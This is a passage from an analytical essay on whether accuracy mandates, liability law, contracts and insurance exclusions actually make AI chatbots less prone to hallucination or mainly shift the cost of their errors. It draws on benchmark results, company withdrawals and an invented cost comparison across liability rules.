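The Chinese duty may still have had an effect, because Chinese models might have been even less accurate without it. American developers had more computing power, which helps a model store more facts. The Hong Kong evaluation also appeared two months before the standard took effect. The tests generally measured the models themselves, not the public chatbots that the regulator assesses, which may add filters and web search.

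Passing China's content test is also weak evidence that a rule had an effect. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, put 2,303 questions to 20 models and had other models mark the answers, with corrections from legal experts. Five of the 11 foreign models met the Chinese threshold. One Claude model had a compliance rate of 98.3%, compared with 98.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3. Anthropic presumably did not train Claude to satisfy the Chinese regulator, so ordinary safety training must be enough to pass most of the test. The widest gaps between Chinese and foreign models were on the constitution and "socialist core values".

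The legal experts in that study sorted bad answers into factual violations and violations of opinion. That distinction is needed here, but Cui and colleagues merged the two groups when they checked the results. They could learn a good deal by publishing the results for each group separately.

### Why Western developers say they work on accuracy

Western researchers were trying to reduce hallucination years before any government wrote an accuracy rule for generative AI. Xu cites a 2020 paper by Joshua Maynez and colleagues on false statements in computer-written summaries. In 2021 Stephanie Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. A year later, OpenAI trained a model on human ratings of its answers. On tasks that required it to use only the text provided, the model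 made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the older GPT-3.

OpenAI published factuality results when it launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Italy's order against ChatGPT came 16 days later, so it cannot have prompted that work. OpenAI responded mostly with notices, forms and age checks, and later with some fine-tuning.

Embarrassment also led Meta to act without a rule requiring it. Xu recalls that the company withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, in November 2022 after users discovered that it invented papers and citations.

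Since then, developers have usually presented accuracy as a matter of quality or safety. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes reducing hallucination as a focus of training and reports test results with and without web browsing, but it doesn't link those tests to a legal duty. Commercial benchmarks give developers another reason to reduce hallucination. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper behind Artificial Analysis' test, presents its penalty for wrong guesses as useful to people choosing a model. DeepSeek updated V4 Flash in July 2026, three months after the model had shown a hallucination rate of 96% on the same benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model's score had risen by 7 points purely because it hallucinated less. China was running a campaign against the misuse of AI at the time, but the published targets did not include ordinary factual errors.

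When China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, DeepSeek published an explanation of how its models work. It listed better training data, further training and retrieval as ways to reduce hallucination, and admitted that it could not eliminate the problem. The rules may well have prompted DeepSeek to publish the explanation, but that doesn't mean they also prompted its measures to reduce hallucination.

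Developers may sometimes influence the law rather than the reverse. In November 2025 Anthropic published a prompt-pair test of political even-handedness, the same kind of test that the US Energy Department's contract clause mentions. President Trump's order on "woke AI" came four months earlier and may have encouraged it, but Anthropic wrote that it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024.

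The lack of references to legal duties in companies' public documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawyers have good reason to keep such references out. A sentence like "we added this check to avoid negligence claims" could help a claimant argue that earlier versions were negligent. Emails and meeting notes would be more revealing, and lawsuits such as Robby Starbuck's case against Google could make some of them public.

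The early research shows that developers did not need a rule specifically about AI accuracy to start on the problem. Existing law may also have influenced them, since defamation and negligence law long predate ChatGPT and a company planning a chatbot in 2021 could have worried about both.

### Warnings, contracts and withdrawn features

The company responses that outsiders can most easily connect to legal risk don't change the model. Nearly every chatbot now carries a warning that it can make mistakes, although courts disagree about how much protection such a warning gives. OpenAI's American terms of use from December 2024 go further, telling users not to rely on the company's output as their only source of truth. They also limit what the company owes a user to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, so the limit for someone with a free account is $100.

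In October 2025 OpenAI reissued its usage policies, which prohibit using its services for personalised medical or legal advice without involving a licensed professional. Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed.

Providers have also accepted some of their customers' legal risks. By early 2024 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over generated content. These promises, called *indemnities*, generally do not cover false statements, so a clinic whose chatbot gives a wrong dose will usually have to handle the patient's claim on its own. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) uses the Air Canada case to argue that a business that puts a chatbot on its website is in the same position.

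#### Insurers leave the risk with the deployer

The clinic's insurer may not pay, because insurers are increasingly reluctant to cover AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers were preparing to exclude these risks. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through two common kinds of policy: general liability, which covers injuries and often defamation, and professional liability, which covers bad advice. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, had released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One of them applies only to the part of the cover that includes defamation.

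Many other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a report in which a think tank warns that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. Adding an exclusion may not end the disputes. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new wording too, because ordinary businesses now use AI to draft marketing material and screen job applicants. If a receptionist uses a chatbot to polish a letter and the letter contains a wrong dose, it may be unclear whether the error arose from AI. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, as saying that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

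Insurers are acting mostly on fear because they have few past claims to learn from. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) covers a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only use AI barely appear. Excluding AI from insurance coverage may make a chatbot more accurate, but only indirectly, if a clinic using it responds by demanding better test results from the provider or dropping the product.

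Some insurance rewards accuracy directly. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, developed with the company Armilla, for losses when an AI tool performs much worse than in an initial test. The insurer has to know how accurate the tool is before it can set a price, which gives the customer a reason to measure accuracy.

#### Google's two withdrawals

In October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a US senator, complained to Google that its model Gemma had defamed her by inventing an accusation of sexual misconduct. Google soon removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try out its models. It said Gemma was meant for developers, not for members of the public with factual questions. Developers could still use the same model through other channels.

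The withdrawal made voters less likely to read the false accusation, but it did not make Gemma more truthful. Gemma 3 had by far the highest hallucination rate of the main models in *PhantomBench*, which suggests that the problem went well beyond one senator.

Google made its second withdrawal after the Guardian reported in January 2026 that AI Overviews gave misleading medical information. For example, they listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that results depend on things like age and sex, so a seriously ill person could have wrongly concluded that they were healthy. Google removed the summaries for some of these searches, but they still appeared when the searches were worded slightly differently.

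Both changes followed complaints, and fear of a lawsuit may have contributed, at least in the senator's case. But bad publicity explains them equally well, and it also explains Meta's withdrawal of Galactica.

### What a provider would buy under each rule

In an invented example, a provider's chatbot makes errors that cause $2 million of harm a year. A warning would cost $50,000 and prevent 2% of the harm, or $40,000. Software that checks every answer against its source would cost $1 million and prevent 70%, or $1.4 million. Assume for now that everyone who suffers a loss claims it, and that a provider at fault has to pay for all the harm.

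Under strict liability the provider pays for all the remaining harm, whatever precautions it takes. Its total cost is then:

*Nothing: $2,000,000*

*Warning only: $50,000 + $1,960,000 = $2,010,000*

*Source check only: $1,000,000 + $600,000 = $1,600,000*

The provider buys the source check. It does not bother with the warning, which costs more than the harm it prevents.

Now suppose that the provider is liable only if it was at fault, and that courts accept a warning as reasonable care. The provider spends $50,000 on the warning and owes no damages. The source check would cost another $1 million without reducing what it owes. If courts instead require the source check, the provider buys it, because the check costs $1 million and the damages would be $2 million.

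| Rule | What the provider buys | What the provider pays | What users bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | $0 | $2 million |
| Strict liability | Source check | $1.6 million | $0 |
| Fault, and a warning is enough | Warning | $50,000 | $1.96 million |
| Fault, and the check is required | Source check | $1 million | $600,000 |

Strict liability and the demanding fault rule produce the same chatbot with the same errors and differ only in who bears the remaining $600,000. Whether a law improves the model is therefore a separate question from whether it makes the provider pay. The lenient fault rule does neither, and it wastes $10,000 because the provider spends $50,000 to spare its users $40,000.

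Even under the lenient rule, the provider would buy the check if customer demand for accuracy brought in more than $1 million of extra profit, so an outsider who saw the provider install it could not tell whether the reason was legal liability or customer demand.

The results also depend on how many people claim. Many users never discover that an answer was wrong, and others won't sue over a small loss. If the provider has to pay for only half of the harm, the source check saves it $700,000 under strict liability and is no longer worth $1 million. The break-even point is about 71%:

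*$1,000,000 / $1,400,000 ≈ 0.71*

Under the demanding fault rule, the provider buys the check if people claim for more than 50% of the harm, because skipping the check would expose it to liability for the full $2 million. The rule's advantage is smaller in practice because courts often award only the losses that the missing precaution would have prevented.

Insurance can also remove the incentive. If an insurer pays all the claims and charges the same premium with or without the check, the provider gains nothing by installing it. An insurer that measured accuracy could reduce the premium by up to $1.4 million, enough to make the check worthwhile.

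### The case that mandates improve models

Supporters of mandates can point to China's political restrictions as evidence that rules can change models. The regulator specified what it wanted, required companies to test for it with hundreds of questions, and made approval depend on the result. Chinese models then behaved differently from others in a way that customers had little reason to want. On this view, the accuracy duty achieved so little because the official assessment barely tests accuracy, and a more rigorous test would make companies work seriously on it.

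A regulator could probably reduce errors by limiting wrong guesses, as long as it also required enough right answers to keep the chatbot useful. Accuracy is much harder to teach than avoiding a topic such as Tiananmen, which a developer can train a model to do in a few weeks, because nobody can train a model to know every birthday. But a model can also avoid errors by admitting ignorance, and GLM-5 shows how quickly a developer can train one to do that.

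Courts could have a similar effect over time. The Hangzhou court expected a provider to use industry-standard accuracy measures, and a Munich injunction now bans Google from repeating particular falsehoods. A company that expects such decisions has a reason to install checks before anyone sues, and outsiders would never hear of the errors those checks prevented.

### The case that they mainly move the cost

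Sceptics can reply that accuracy has followed competition and research more closely than law. Developers worked on hallucination before the rules existed, and American models became more accurate without a general legal duty to be accurate. Chinese models are subject to such a duty, yet they range from very good to very poor at avoiding false statements. The visible effects of legal risk are usually warnings, liability caps, insurance exclusions or withheld features.

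This argument relies heavily on what companies choose to publish. Anyone can read a warning or a contract, but few outsiders know why a company's engineers changed the training data. Responses outside the model may therefore look more important than they are. The comparison between countries is also crude, because Chinese and American companies differ in money, chips and talent as well as in the laws they face.

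Moving the cost can also be worthwhile in itself. The passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misled got his money back, which was fair whether or not the airline later improved the chatbot. The least attractive rule is one that leaves the loss with the user because the provider displayed a warning. The insurers' exclusions could similarly leave a small deployer to bear the loss.

China's rules have very probably changed models' political answers, but nobody has yet shown that any country's rules have made models more accurate on ordinary facts. It is too early to tell in Europe, where Article 15 of the AI Act does not yet apply and the new product liability rules are only just starting. The US government's main contract clause on truthfulness is also very recent, so a study that found no effect from any of these measures would mean very little yet.

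Europe may eventually provide a better test, because hiring tools launched before 2 December 2027 will mostly be exempt from Article 15, while later ones must comply. Researchers could give both groups the same job applications before and after that date and see whether the newer tools improved faster. Companies with weak products have the most reason to launch early, so researchers would have to allow for that.
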